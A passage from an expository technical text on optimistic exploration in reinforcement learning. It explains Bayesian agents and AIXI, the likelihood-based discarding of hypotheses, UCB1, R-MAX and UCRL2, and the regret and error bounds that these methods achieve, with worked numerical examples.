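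They then proved that the controller's rule is close to the optimal one except at times whose number grows no faster than the penalty weight. The system may be unstable at those times, but they are too rare to keep the average cost from reaching the optimum. The proof requires normally distributed noise, a fully observed state and a bounded set of candidates with the truth in its interior. The controller must also search all its past data each time it updates the estimate, and Campi and Kumar left open how to avoid this.

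In one case, a false estimate does no harm even without a bonus or penalty. *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System* (Campi and Kumar, 1996) contrasts this case with its own problem. If the controller's objective is to minimise only the variance of the output, regardless of control effort, its estimates may converge to false values and its behaviour will still be optimal.

In *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) proved that the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters, unless a simpler controller would do equally well. With positive probability the limit differs from the true parameters, and in some cases it always does.

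The heating example shows why it is enough to know a and b up to a common multiple. If effort carries no penalty, the best rule cancels the whole predicted deviation, so u = −(a/b)·x. Doubling or halving both a and b leaves their ratio unchanged, so the rule stays the same.

In this simple system, the lowest achievable variance of x is the variance of the noise, for any a and any nonzero b. All the candidate models therefore have the same best achievable performance, so none of them can be pessimistic. If the objective also penalizes effort, the best achievable performance differs between models, and a controller can get stuck on a pessimistic one.

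### Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent can get stuck in the same way as the certainty-equivalent controller, even though it does not commit to one hypothesis. It gives every hypothesis a prior probability, updates these probabilities as observations arrive, and follows the policy with the highest average value under them. This average includes the benefit of anything the agent might learn along the way, but the agent can still explore too little.

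Suppose that a Bayesian agent in the three-option example gives probability w to the true environment and the rest to Hypothesis 3. With γ = 0.9, taking A forever is worth 5. Trying C is worth 8 in the true environment. Under Hypothesis 3, it is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, because the agent gets 0.1 once and then goes back to A. The agent therefore does better by trying C only if w is above about 0.12. An agent with a lower w takes A forever, and since both hypotheses predict 0.5 for A, w never changes. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, tries C whenever w is above about 0.013.

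The best-known Bayesian agent of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. In its usual form, it considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. No real computer could run it, but it models an agent with unlimited computing power.

Sunehag and Hutter use the row of six positions described earlier to illustrate AIXI's difficulty. Only the reward at the right end, +1 or −1, is in doubt. The environment with the good right end is no simpler than the other, so a preference for simplicity gives it no extra weight. Suppose the two environments have equal weight and γ is 0.9. Walking to the right end has a value of about 3.1 if the end is good and −6.1 if it is bad and the agent has to walk back. The average is −1.5, so the agent stays at the left end. It receives 0 at every step, as both hypotheses predict, and never finds out whether the right end is good. It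 would set out only if γ were about 0.93 or more.

Sunehag and Hutter's solution is to add a hypothesis in which the right end gives a very high reward. Suppose this reward is 3 and all three hypotheses have equal weight. Setting out then has an average value of 4.4, which is more than the 3.1 available if the right end really gives +1. The agent walks to the end and discovers the truth because it gave some weight to a false, overly favourable hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI's behaviour becomes nearly optimal if its overall beliefs remain optimistic in this sense and give the true environment some weight. They note that giving the true environment some weight is not enough on its own.

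Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. The general difficulty is that an agent's choices depend only on its history. If it settles on action A in one environment, it also settles on A in every other environment that differs only in what action C would give, including any where C is excellent.

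In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of its weight to an environment where any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. The prior still gives some probability to every computable environment, including the true one. An agent with this prior follows the chosen policy, however poor, as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter proved that such a prior exists for every computable policy.

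If we replace Hypothesis 3 in the three-option example with the belief that anything other than A leads to zero reward forever, trying C is worth 8w, compared with 5 for A. The agent therefore tries C only if w is above 0.625. With γ = 0.99, the values become 80w and 50, so the threshold is the same. A higher γ helped when the agent risked only one bad step, but it doesn't help here because the possible permanent loss grows in proportion to the possible gain.

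Given its beliefs, the Bayesian agent is not making a mistake. Sunehag and Hutter derive Bayesian behaviour from a set of axioms for rational choice, and they have to weaken one axiom to allow optimism. The strict axioms require an agent to accept a bet exactly when it would reject the opposite bet, but their optimist may be willing to accept either. They argue that this is acceptable because the agent does not take both bets at once, and because it may have to accept a bet to learn how it turns out. What it learns early can raise its later earnings.

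### The same problem in economics

Economists call it incomplete learning when a rational decision-maker stops experimenting before finding the best option. Rothschild (1974) gave the classic example in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*. A shop repeatedly chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted profit. Rothschild proved that, with positive probability, the shop ends up charging the less profitable price forever. Two identical shops with different early customers can settle on different prices, which could explain why prices for the same product vary.

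In a self-confirming equilibrium, the players' uncontradicted beliefs can also conflict with one another, a possibility that Fudenberg and Levine (1993) analysed in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*.

Suppose two partners each receive 1 as long as neither ends their arrangement. If either ends it, a third player decides which partner receives 3 and which receives nothing. Each partner expects the third player to favour the other, so neither ends the arrangement and the third player never chooses. The two expectations cannot both be right. If the third player would favour the first partner with probability p, ending the arrangement is worth 3p to the first partner and 3(1 − p) to the second, and at least one of these is 1.5 or more. At least one partner is therefore giving up 0.5 or more each time, and neither ever observes anything that would reveal the loss.

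## What counts as a contradiction when outcomes are random?

When outcomes are random, experience rarely proves a hypothesis false. Suppose a hypothesis says that a slot machine pays out nine times in ten, and the machine then fails ten times in a row. Under the hypothesis, this run has a probability of one in ten billion, which is not zero. An optimistic agent that waited for an impossible outcome might play this machine forever, so it needs a rule for how improbable the data must be before it rejects a hypothesis. If the rule is too strict, the agent may discard the true hypothesis, and the argument for optimism depends on that hypothesis staying in the class.

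### Discarding by likelihood

Sunehag and Hutter base their rule on likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. Their Algorithm 3 starts with a finite class M of hypotheses and a threshold z between 0 and 1, and repeats three steps.

1. Among the remaining hypotheses and all policies, find the pair with the highest value, and take the action that this policy prescribes.
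2. Record the observation and reward.
3. Discard for good every hypothesis whose likelihood is no more than z times the highest likelihood of any hypothesis in M.

Likelihoods have to be judged relative to each other, because they all shrink as data accumulate. Even the correct model of a fair coin gives any particular sequence of 100 tosses a probability below 10⁻³⁰.

Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives nothing. The agent's class contains the true hypothesis and a false one in which that probability is 0.9. Under both hypotheses, a second option always gives 0.6. The optimistic agent plans with the false hypothesis, so it tries the first option and gets 0.1 less per try on average than it would from the second.

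Each success is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one, and each failure is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. The likelihood ratio is the product of these factors. Its natural logarithm rises by 0.59 after a success and falls by 1.61 after a failure, so it falls by about 0.51 per try on average. To reach a threshold of z = 0.01, the logarithm must fall by 4.6, which takes about nine tries. The agent then discards the false hypothesis and switches to the option that gives a reward of 0.6, having lost about 1 in total reward. The timing depends on luck. For example, three failures at the start bring the ratio down to 0.008, already below the threshold.

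The agent has to choose its hypothesis again at every step, because a hypothesis can stop being optimistic while it still fits the data. Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Under hypothesis X, the red room is worth 10 and the blue room 2, an average of 6. Under hypothesis Y, both are worth 5. The agent goes through the door because of X and ends up in the blue room. This outcome had a probability of one half under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence against X. But the blue room is worth only 2 under X and 5 under Y, so the optimistic agent plans with Y from here on. As explained earlier, this cannot happen in a deterministic environment.

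The agent can also compare each likelihood with a weighted average over the class instead of the maximum, discarding hypotheses whose posterior probability has become too low. Sunehag and Hutter note that the two tests differ only by a constant factor.

A third test ignores observations and checks only predicted rewards. Sunehag and Hutter take it from an earlier agent by Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag. Whenever the most optimistic and most pessimistic remaining hypotheses make sufficiently different predictions for the chosen action, at least one of them must be noticeably wrong. The agent adds up the differences between the actual rewards and each hypothesis's predictions, and it discards a hypothesis when the total is too large to be chance. With this test, Sunehag and Hutter can bound the number of errors for an agent that maximizes only the next reward. They believe a similar bound holds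 for the likelihood test but do not prove it. Testing observations as well as rewards uses more of the data, but observations can be extremely complex, and many of their details may be irrelevant to reward. Sunehag and Hutter take no definite position on which test is better.

### The risk of discarding the truth

Algorithm 3 discards the true hypothesis only if some false one fits the data at least 1/z times as well. With z = 0.01, a false hypothesis would have to fit at least 100 times as well. The agent checks for this at every step, forever, but the chance that it ever happens is small.

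In the example, the likelihood ratio is multiplied by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average factor is 1. More generally, when the truth generates the data, the expected ratio for any false hypothesis in any environment never rises above its starting value of 1. The ratio usually shrinks, but rare runs in which it grows large keep the average up.

The ratio therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. If this gambler had more than a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 100, they could stop there and have an expected fortune above 1, which is impossible with fair games. Doob's inequality gives the general result that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 1/z is at most z, however long the agent continues and however it chooses its actions.

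There are |M| − 1 false hypotheses, where |M| is the number of hypotheses in the class, so the chance that any of them ever displaces the truth is at most

z(|M| − 1).

With 11 hypotheses and z = 0.01, the risk is at most 10 per cent. A lower threshold reduces the risk but means the agent takes longer to discard false hypotheses, although the delay grows slowly. With z = 0.001, the risk is at most 1 per cent, and the agent in the example needs about 14 tries instead of nine. With 1,000 hypotheses and a risk of at most 10 per cent, it needs about 18 tries.

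This bound is useless for an infinite class, where some false hypothesis very close to the truth will usually fit slightly better than the truth. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* covers some infinite classes, including all MDPs with a given number of states. For these classes, the agent also keeps every hypothesis within a certain distance of one that passes the test, and this distance shrinks towards zero.

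*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) uses the likelihood test for large classes of environments that the agent can only partly observe. The agent keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest, and plans with the most optimistic of these. This is the same test with z = e^(−β), so z = 0.01 corresponds to β = 4.6. For an infinite class, β grows with the logarithm of the number of small regions needed to cover the class, which replaces the number of hypotheses. The agent may also follow the optimistic policy for a while and then try fixed sequences of actions, because ordinary observations may reveal too little about the hidden state. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts this method to quantum systems whose hidden memory affects later measurements.

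### Why a surviving hypothesis agrees with the truth

The agent might never rule out a false hypothesis. In that case, it earns what it expects only if the hypothesis is right about the path the agent actually takes.

In repeated independent trials, each trial adds the same average amount of evidence against a hypothesis that predicts the wrong odds, so the total eventually passes any threshold. In a general environment, a hypothesis can become less wrong over time. Suppose the true probability of success is always 0.5, and a hypothesis puts it at 0.5 + 0.4/t on try number t. It predicts 0.9 on the first try, 0.7 on the second and 0.504 on the hundredth. The average evidence against it adds up to only about 0.7 nats over all time, so an agent with a threshold of 4.6 nats will probably never discard it. The agent has little reason to discard it, since its predictions approach the true probability.

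Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved that if the truth generates the data, then with probability 1 either the likelihood ratio of a hypothesis to the truth goes to zero, or the hypothesis's predictions merge with the true ones. Merging means that the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the hypothesis and the truth give to any future event, shrinks to zero. These events include statements about the entire future. An example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* is the claim that all ravens are black, which concerns infinitely many unseen ravens. Hutter's result extends a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins (1962), which applies only when the ratio is certain not to go to zero.

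Two hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions about the future also assign nearly the same value to the agent's policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, these values differ by at most d/(1 − γ), where d is the distance between the predictions. For γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.1.

Sunehag and Hutter apply these results to Algorithm 3. If the ratio for a false hypothesis goes to zero, it eventually falls below z and the agent discards the hypothesis. Any false hypothesis that the agent never discards must therefore merge with the truth along the agent's path. Because the class is finite, there is a time after which the agent discards no more hypotheses and all the remaining ones agree closely about the value of what it is doing.

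The agent may still switch between hypotheses, so the proof again uses the composite of the hypotheses in use, here called ν̂. With π° again standing for the agent's entire way of behaving, at any late enough history h,

V(π°, μ, h) ≈ V(π°, ν̂, h)  (the remaining hypotheses agree on-path)

≥ the highest V(π, ν, h) for any policy π and remaining hypothesis ν  (optimism)

≥ V*(μ, h)  (the truth is still in the class).

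The middle line holds because the agent switches only to a hypothesis that predicts at least as much reward from that point on, so switching cannot lower the predicted total.

The conclusion, Theorem 37, is that with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), for every ε > 0 there is a time after which the agent's value is always within ε of the best possible. (The last line of the printed proof mistakenly gives z(|M| − 1), the bound on the probability of failure, as the probability of success.) The theorem is weaker than its deterministic counterpart, which guarantees exactly optimal behaviour with certainty.

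The theorem also does not specify when the time will come. In Hutter's example, one hypothesis predicts the digit 1 forever, but the true sequence is n ones followed by zeros. The false hypothesis predicts perfectly for n steps, and n can be arbitrarily large.

Merging alone would not make the agent's behaviour good. Hutter warns that following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea, because such an agent does not explore properly. It can get stuck, as the certainty-equivalent controller did.

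### Beliefs that need no discarding

Sunehag and Hutter also describe an optimistic agent that never discards anything. It chooses between beliefs, each of which is a weighted average of many hypotheses. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a hypothesis that fits the observations badly loses weight within each belief.

This works if every belief gives the true environment some weight, however small. If a belief gives the truth a weight of 0.05, it gives any data at least 0.05 times the probability that the truth gives them. Its likelihood ratio therefore can't go to zero, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem the belief must merge with the truth on-path. This guarantee doesn't apply to a single false hypothesis. In the example of the option that pays half the time, an optimist that never discarded the estimate of 0.9 would keep trying the option forever.

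The earlier result for AIXI, Theorem 19, covers an agent with one belief. It requires that belief to be optimistic from some time onward, and AIXI did not meet this condition on the row of six positions.

Theorem 21 relaxes this condition for an agent with a finite set of beliefs. At each step, the agent finds the belief and policy with the highest value and takes the action that policy prescribes. Every belief must still give the truth some weight, but only one has to be optimistic at any time, and it need not always be the same one. With probability 1, the agent then comes within any ε of the best value and stays there. Sunehag and Hutter call this agent optimistic AIXI.

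The Bayesian agent that had to choose between options A and C shows the difference. It tried C only if it gave the true environment a weight above about 0.12. Suppose it now has two beliefs, which give the true environment weights of 0.05 and 0.5. With only the first belief, the agent would take A forever, for a value of 5. Under the second, trying C is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 6.3, so the agent tries it. C gives a reward of 0.8, which raises the weight of the true environment to 1 in both beliefs, and the agent gets a value of 8 from then on. The second belief was not optimistic at the start, since 6.3 is less than 8, but the theorem requires optimism only from some later time, and here trying C once is enough to produce it.

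Using several beliefs also makes AIXI less dependent on an arbitrary choice of programming language. AIXI prefers simpler environments, and how simple an environment is depends on the language used to describe it. Attempts to find a single natural choice of language have failed. Sunehag and Hutter suggest using several plausible ones, such as C, Haskell and the lambda calculus, with one belief for each. They say this alleviates the problem without fully solving it. Even a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter constructed gives the true environment some weight, so it would do no lasting harm in such a set as long as another belief was optimistic.

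### Intervals that refute part of a model

A hypothesis about a bandit is simpler to test because it is a list of average rewards, one per machine, and the agent can test each entry separately. If machine A does worse than expected, this counts against every list with a high figure for A, whatever its figures for the other machines.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a method of this kind, UCB1. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent begins by playing each machine once. After that, at time t, it plays the machine with the highest value of

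average reward so far + c,  where c = √(2 ln t / s)

and s is the number of times it has played that machine. The machine's confidence interval runs from c below its average to c above it, so the interval is 2c wide. UCB1 acts on the most favourable list that the intervals allow, the one that puts every machine at the top of its interval.

Suppose for now that each machine's true average lies within its interval. Write m* for the true average of the best machine and m for that of the machine the agent plays. Then

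m* ≤ the top of the best machine's interval  (the interval contains m*)

≤ the top of the played machine's interval  (the agent chose the highest top)

≤ m + 2c  (the interval contains m).

The expected loss from the play, m* − m, is therefore at most the width of the played machine's interval. This is the numerical form of the argument for unrefuted optimism. The agent can lose a lot only when the interval is wide, and then playing that machine again narrows it.

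The same inequality limits how often the agent plays a bad machine. Let Δ be the gap m* − m. The agent can play the machine only while 2c is at least Δ. Since c = √(2 ln t / s), this means that s is at most 8 ln t / Δ². After n plays in all, the agent has therefore played this machine at most about 8 ln n / Δ² times. Each play loses Δ on average, so the machine adds at most about

8 ln n / Δ

to the regret. For a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 plays, the bound is about 820 plays of the worse machine and a regret of 246. A million plays raise these figures only to about 1,230 and 368.

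The intervals sometimes fail to contain the true averages. A standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities limits the chance that an average based on s plays is too high by c or more to at most t⁻⁴, and the same limit holds for being too low. The number of plays depends on earlier luck, so the proof adds these chances over every possible pair of play counts for the two machines. There are at most t² pairs, so the total at time t is at most 2/t². The sum over all time is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. Rounding adds at most one more, so together they add no more than about 4.3 expected plays for each bad machine.

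UCB1 never rejects a machine permanently. The term ln t keeps growing, so the interval of a neglected machine slowly widens until the agent tries it again. UCB1 avoids Algorithm 3's fixed risk of permanently rejecting the true model, but its repeated checks make the regret grow logarithmically with time.

Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any method that does well whatever the odds. In the long run, such a method must play a worse machine at least about ln n / D times, where D is the average evidence per play, in nats, that the machine is not as good as the best one. If the best machine pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, D is 0.51, as in the earlier example. For 10,000 plays, ln n / D is then about 18, while UCB1's upper bound is about 460. The difference is partly because UCB1's intervals must be valid for any rewards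 between 0 and 1.

Narrower intervals often work better in practice. Auer and colleagues tested a variant of UCB1 that also uses the observed variance of the rewards, which makes its intervals at most about 35 per cent as wide. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a bound on its regret. If the intervals are too narrow, the top of the best machine's interval can fall below that machine's true average, and the agent may then neglect it for a long time. The agent wastes plays when the intervals are too wide, because it keeps trying machines it could already have ruled out. In *Optimally Confident UCB*, Lattimore (2015) chose the confidence level to balance these two risks. His algorithm's regret grows at the best possible rate both for a bandit with fixed gaps and for the hardest bandit of a given size.

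## How much reward is lost before the wrong hypotheses are discarded?

In a deterministic environment, an optimistic agent falls more than ε short of the best policy only in the last steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one false hypothesis, so the total number of such steps is at most the number of false hypotheses times the effective horizon. This bound is modest for ten hypotheses, but even a small problem can allow so many hypotheses that the bound becomes enormous. The useful bounds come from algorithms in which one observation tests many hypotheses at once.

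### One horizon for each contradiction

As explained earlier, the ε-errors before a contradiction all fall within its last ℓ = log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ steps. If K contradictions occur in all, the agent therefore makes at most K·ℓ errors. No observation ever contradicts the true environment, so K is at most |M| − 1, where |M| is the number of hypotheses. Since −log γ is at least 1 − γ, the number of ε-errors is at most

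(|M| − 1) · (−log(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

This is Theorem 29 in Sunehag and Hutter. The earlier version, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, has |M| in place of |M| − 1.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, each false hypothesis can cause at most 691 errors, so a class of ten hypotheses, nine of them false, allows about 6,200. Halving ε adds only 69 errors per false hypothesis. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.99999 has a much larger effect, allowing up to 1.4 million errors per false hypothesis. The bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so it does not replace the theorem that the agent's behaviour eventually becomes exactly optimal.

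The possible shortfall is smaller when the hypothesis stays right for longer. For γ = 0.99, it is at most 37 when the hypothesis is right about the next 100 steps, 4.9 for 300 steps, and 0.1 for 688 steps.

The agent often loses far less than the bound allows. In the example with options A, B and C, the bound is 92 errors for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, but the agent makes only one, because the false hypothesis is wrong about the first reward. On the row of six positions with a bad right end, the agent makes an error on each of the five steps before the contradiction, since turning back would have been better. It makes none on the way home, because walking home is then optimal. A hypothesis can cause errors over a whole horizon only if it predicts a large reward far ahead and is right about everything on the way there.

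Theorem 29 also doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. An agent may follow a false hypothesis for a million steps without loss, then make its errors just before the hypothesis's first wrong prediction.

### The price of random outcomes

When outcomes are random, one surprise is not enough to discard a hypothesis, so each false hypothesis can cause more errors. Sunehag and Hutter's Theorem 41 bounds the number of errors for an optimistic agent that maximizes only the next reward (γ = 0) and uses the test that checks predicted rewards.

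If the true environment is still in the class, the highest reward predicted for the chosen action by any remaining hypothesis is at least the best achievable reward, and the lowest is at most the action's true average reward. The agent's shortfall is therefore at most the difference between these two predictions. The agent can make an ε-error only when this difference is large, and in that case trying the action gives evidence against at least one of the two hypotheses.

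The average of n random rewards typically strays from its expected value by about 1/√n, so it takes about 1/ε² rewards to expose a prediction that is wrong by ε. With |M| hypotheses, the agent makes at most about

|M| / ε²

ε-errors, up to constants and logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, this is 1,000.

Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that a similar bound holds for optimistic agents that look further ahead. Lattimore and colleagues had already proved one for every γ below 1, but for a different agent, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning). If the remaining hypotheses disagree enough about the value of some policy, MERL follows, for a full effective horizon, the policy they disagree about most, then compares the reward it received with the reward each hypothesis predicted. An optimistic agent that chooses again at every step may abandon a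 plan before the predicted reward is due, which makes its hypotheses harder to test. According to Sunehag and Hutter, a proof for the optimistic agent would be even harder than the one for MERL, which was difficult although MERL was designed to make a proof possible.

MERL's bound is |M|/(ε²(1 − γ)³), again up to constants and logarithms. For ten hypotheses, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is a billion errors, compared with 6,200 in the deterministic case. The full bound in the proof also includes a factor of 65,536 and the square of a logarithm.

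### Why the bound grows with the number of hypotheses

No agent can avoid this growth in general. Suppose there are N buttons, and one gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it, while the others give nothing. The class contains one hypothesis for each button, under which that button is the winning one. Each failed press refutes one hypothesis, so an unlucky agent fails N − 1 times. If the winning button is equally likely to be any of them, even the best agent fails (N − 1)/2 times on average. Optimism does not help the agent choose the order in which to try the buttons, because all the hypotheses have the same best value.

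Lattimore and colleagues use a random version of this problem to prove a lower bound, a number of errors that no algorithm can beat on every environment in the class. Each of N actions leads to either a good outcome, worth up to 1/(1 − γ), or a bad one, worth almost nothing. All the actions have the same chance of the good outcome except one, whose chance is higher by ε(1 − γ). An agent needs about 1/(ε(1 − γ))² tries to detect such a small difference, and each try takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps, because the good outcome pays out gradually. For N actions, the product is

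N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

which matches MERL's bound up to logarithms.

Linear growth is a serious weakness because the number of hypotheses is usually exponential in the size of the problem. For example, an agent in a deterministic MDP with ten states and two actions may know the rewards but not where the actions lead. Each of the 20 state-action pairs can lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ hypotheses. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows 7 × 10²² errors, even though the agent would know the whole MDP after trying each pair once.

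The formula is so far off because it uses the number of false hypotheses in place of K, the number of contradictions. When the agent sees that an action in state 3 leads to state 7, it can discard the nine tenths of the class in which that action leads anywhere else. In this MDP, K is at most 20, so the agent makes at most about 13,800 errors.

### Laws that many hypotheses share

Sunehag and Hutter turn this point into a general theorem by building environments out of laws. They treat each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law predicts some of these features from the history and the next action, and makes no prediction about the rest. A set of laws is complete if its laws together predict every feature in every situation, and coherent if its laws never make conflicting predictions. A complete and coherent set defines exactly one environment.

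In one example, each feature has a fixed value of 0 or 1. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature, such as "feature 7 is always 1". The true environment uses 20 of the laws, so only the other 20 can be contradicted. In general, by Theorem 36, if a class needs at least l laws to define an environment, the number of contradictions is at most the total number of laws minus l. In the example, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this limit lowers the bound on errors from 724 million to about 13,800.

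Even this count overestimates the loss if the agent sees all 20 features at once, because the first observation then refutes every false law. The count of laws is more informative when the agent learns the features one at a time. Suppose a building has 20 rooms, and each room gives either a reward at every step or nothing. The optimistic agent first assumes that all the rooms are good. Each empty room it finds refutes one law and rules out half of the remaining environments. Once the agent finds a good room, it can stay there and loses no reward by not knowing about the other rooms.

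Coherence allows the agent to discard a law permanently. If an environment could combine conflicting laws and follow each only some of the time, a law's failed prediction would refute that environment, but the law might still hold in others.

The laws help only to the extent that environments share them. In the problem with N buttons, each hypothesis is effectively its own law, so the new bound is no better than the old one. The theorem also counts only errors, not the computing time the agent needs to find the most favourable combination of laws, and there may be a million combinations.

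In a second paper, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extend the idea to random environments. They write that their earlier guarantees are impractical because they depend linearly on the number of hypotheses, and they propose the number of laws as a natural measure of the complexity of a class of environments.

### R-MAX

In an MDP, the shared parts are the state-action pairs, each a state and an action available there. A model of the MDP specifies the average reward of each pair and the probability of each possible next state. Because the agent can return to a state and try the same action again, it can estimate each pair separately, and what it learns about one pair is evidence for or against every model.

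Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX algorithm labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. Its model contains the real states and one fictitious state, in which every action gives the maximum reward and leads back to the same state. At first, every pair in the model leads to this fictitious state. The agent records where each pair really leads. When it has tried a pair m times, it marks the pair as known, puts the observed frequencies into the model and makes a new plan. It always follows the plan with the highest predicted reward over the next τ steps, where τ is the time the best policy needs for its average reward to settle near the long-run level.

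The guarantee that R-MAX either does well or learns efficiently comes from a lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the current plan reaches an unknown pair within τ steps. The model is nearly right about the known pairs and too favourable about the unknown ones, so the plan's predicted average reward is at least about as high as that of the best policy. The plan can fall well short of the prediction only when it reaches an unknown pair. Therefore,

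average reward of the plan ≥ average reward of the best policy − p − a small sampling error.

If p is small, the agent is doing nearly as well as possible, and if p is large, it will probably try an unknown pair soon. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this "implicit explore or exploit" because the agent never decides which to do.

With S states and A actions, the agent can try unknown pairs at most S·A·m times. In any period of τ steps where it falls short by more than ε beyond the sampling error, p exceeds ε, so the expected number of such periods is at most S·A·m/ε. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX comes within 2ε of the best average reward after a number of steps polynomial in S, A, τ, 1/ε and 1/δ.

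The polynomial is large because the proof sets m to at least the cube of 4Sτ/ε. For ten states, τ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the agent would have to try each pair 64 trillion times. The result shows that learning time need not grow exponentially with the number of states, as the number of hypotheses does, but it can't be used to estimate how long learning takes.

### UCRL2

R-MAX treats a state-action pair as completely unknown until the agent has tried it m times. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) replaces this abrupt switch with confidence intervals that narrow gradually, as in UCB1. Its algorithm, UCRL2, works in episodes.

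1. For each pair, compute the average reward so far and how often each state followed.
2. Collect all the MDPs whose rewards and probabilities lie within the confidence intervals around these figures.
3. Among these plausible MDPs, find the one with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal in it.
4. Follow this policy until the number of tries of some pair during the episode equals the number before it. Then start a new episode.

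There are infinitely many plausible MDPs, so the agent cannot check them one by one in step 3. Jaksch and colleagues instead combine them into one larger MDP, in which the agent chooses both an action and its transition probabilities, within the confidence intervals. Planning in this larger MDP produces the optimistic model and the policy together.

Step 4 keeps the agent from changing plans too often. In each episode, the agent doubles the number of times it has tried some pair. This can happen at most about log₂ T times per pair in T steps, so with 20 pairs and a million steps, the agent makes a new plan at most about 400 times.

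UCRL2 does not discount future rewards, and Jaksch and colleagues measure its loss by regret, which is the reward it misses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Regret therefore includes reward that UCRL2 misses because it has entered a poor part of the MDP, and this amount depends on how long it takes to get out. To account for this, they introduce the diameter D, the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The row of six positions has a diameter of 5.

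The proof begins with the same comparison as the deterministic argument. Let ρ* be the best average reward in the true MDP and ρ̃ the average reward that the optimistic model predicts. As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, ρ̃ is at least ρ* (apart from a small planning error), so for a reward r,

ρ* − r ≤ ρ̃ − r.

The agent's total regret is at most the reward the model predicted minus the reward the agent received. Part of this difference arises because the model overestimates the immediate rewards, by at most the width of their confidence intervals. The larger part arises because it overestimates the probability of reaching good states. An agent that ends up in a worse state than predicted loses at most about D, because it could travel to the better state in D steps on average and lose at most 1 per step on the way. This part of the loss is therefore at most about D times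 the error in the probabilities, which is at most about √(S/n) after n tries of a state-action pair, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the agent tries a pair n times in all, the terms 1/√1, 1/√2, … , 1/√n add up to about 2√n. The total over all S·A pairs is largest when the agent divides its T steps evenly among them, which gives 2√(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives 2DS√(AT). With the constants and logarithms included, Theorem 2 of Jaksch and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

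regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The average loss per step thus shrinks roughly as 1/√T, but the constant is large. For ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the greatest possible regret for about the first 530 million steps. Another result in the same paper guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 130 billion steps.

R-MAX's guarantee is weaker still. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that it implies regret that grows at best as T^(2/3). If we ignore all other factors, T^(2/3) is 10,000 after a million steps, while √T is 1,000. R-MAX also requires τ in advance, whereas UCRL2 does not require the diameter.

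If the best policy is clearly better than the rest, UCRL2's expected regret grows only logarithmically with T, as UCB1's does, which is slower than √T. It is at most 34²D²S²A·log(T)/g plus a term that does not depend on T, where g is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the second best. The regret therefore grows more slowly when g is large.

The analysis assumes that the MDP stays the same. If it changes, old data may exclude the new MDP from the plausible set. Jaksch and colleagues show that restarting UCRL2 at increasing intervals solves this problem when the number of changes is fixed and known, but the regret then grows as T^(2/3).

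They also prove that for any algorithm, and for all large enough S, A, D and T, some MDP causes an expected regret of at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

Apart from the constant and the logarithm, UCRL2's bound is larger by a factor of √(DS).

### How close the best bounds are to the limit

Since 2010, researchers have closed most of the gaps between the limits on lost reward that optimistic algorithms guarantee in MDPs and the lowest possible limits, sometimes by making the algorithms slightly less optimistic.

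For discounted MDPs, Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved upper and lower bounds on the number of errors that match up to logarithms. Their upper bound, for an algorithm similar to UCRL2, assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states. The best possible rate is

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

up to logarithms. This is the formula for a general class with the number of hypotheses replaced by the number of state-action pairs. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, that number is 20.

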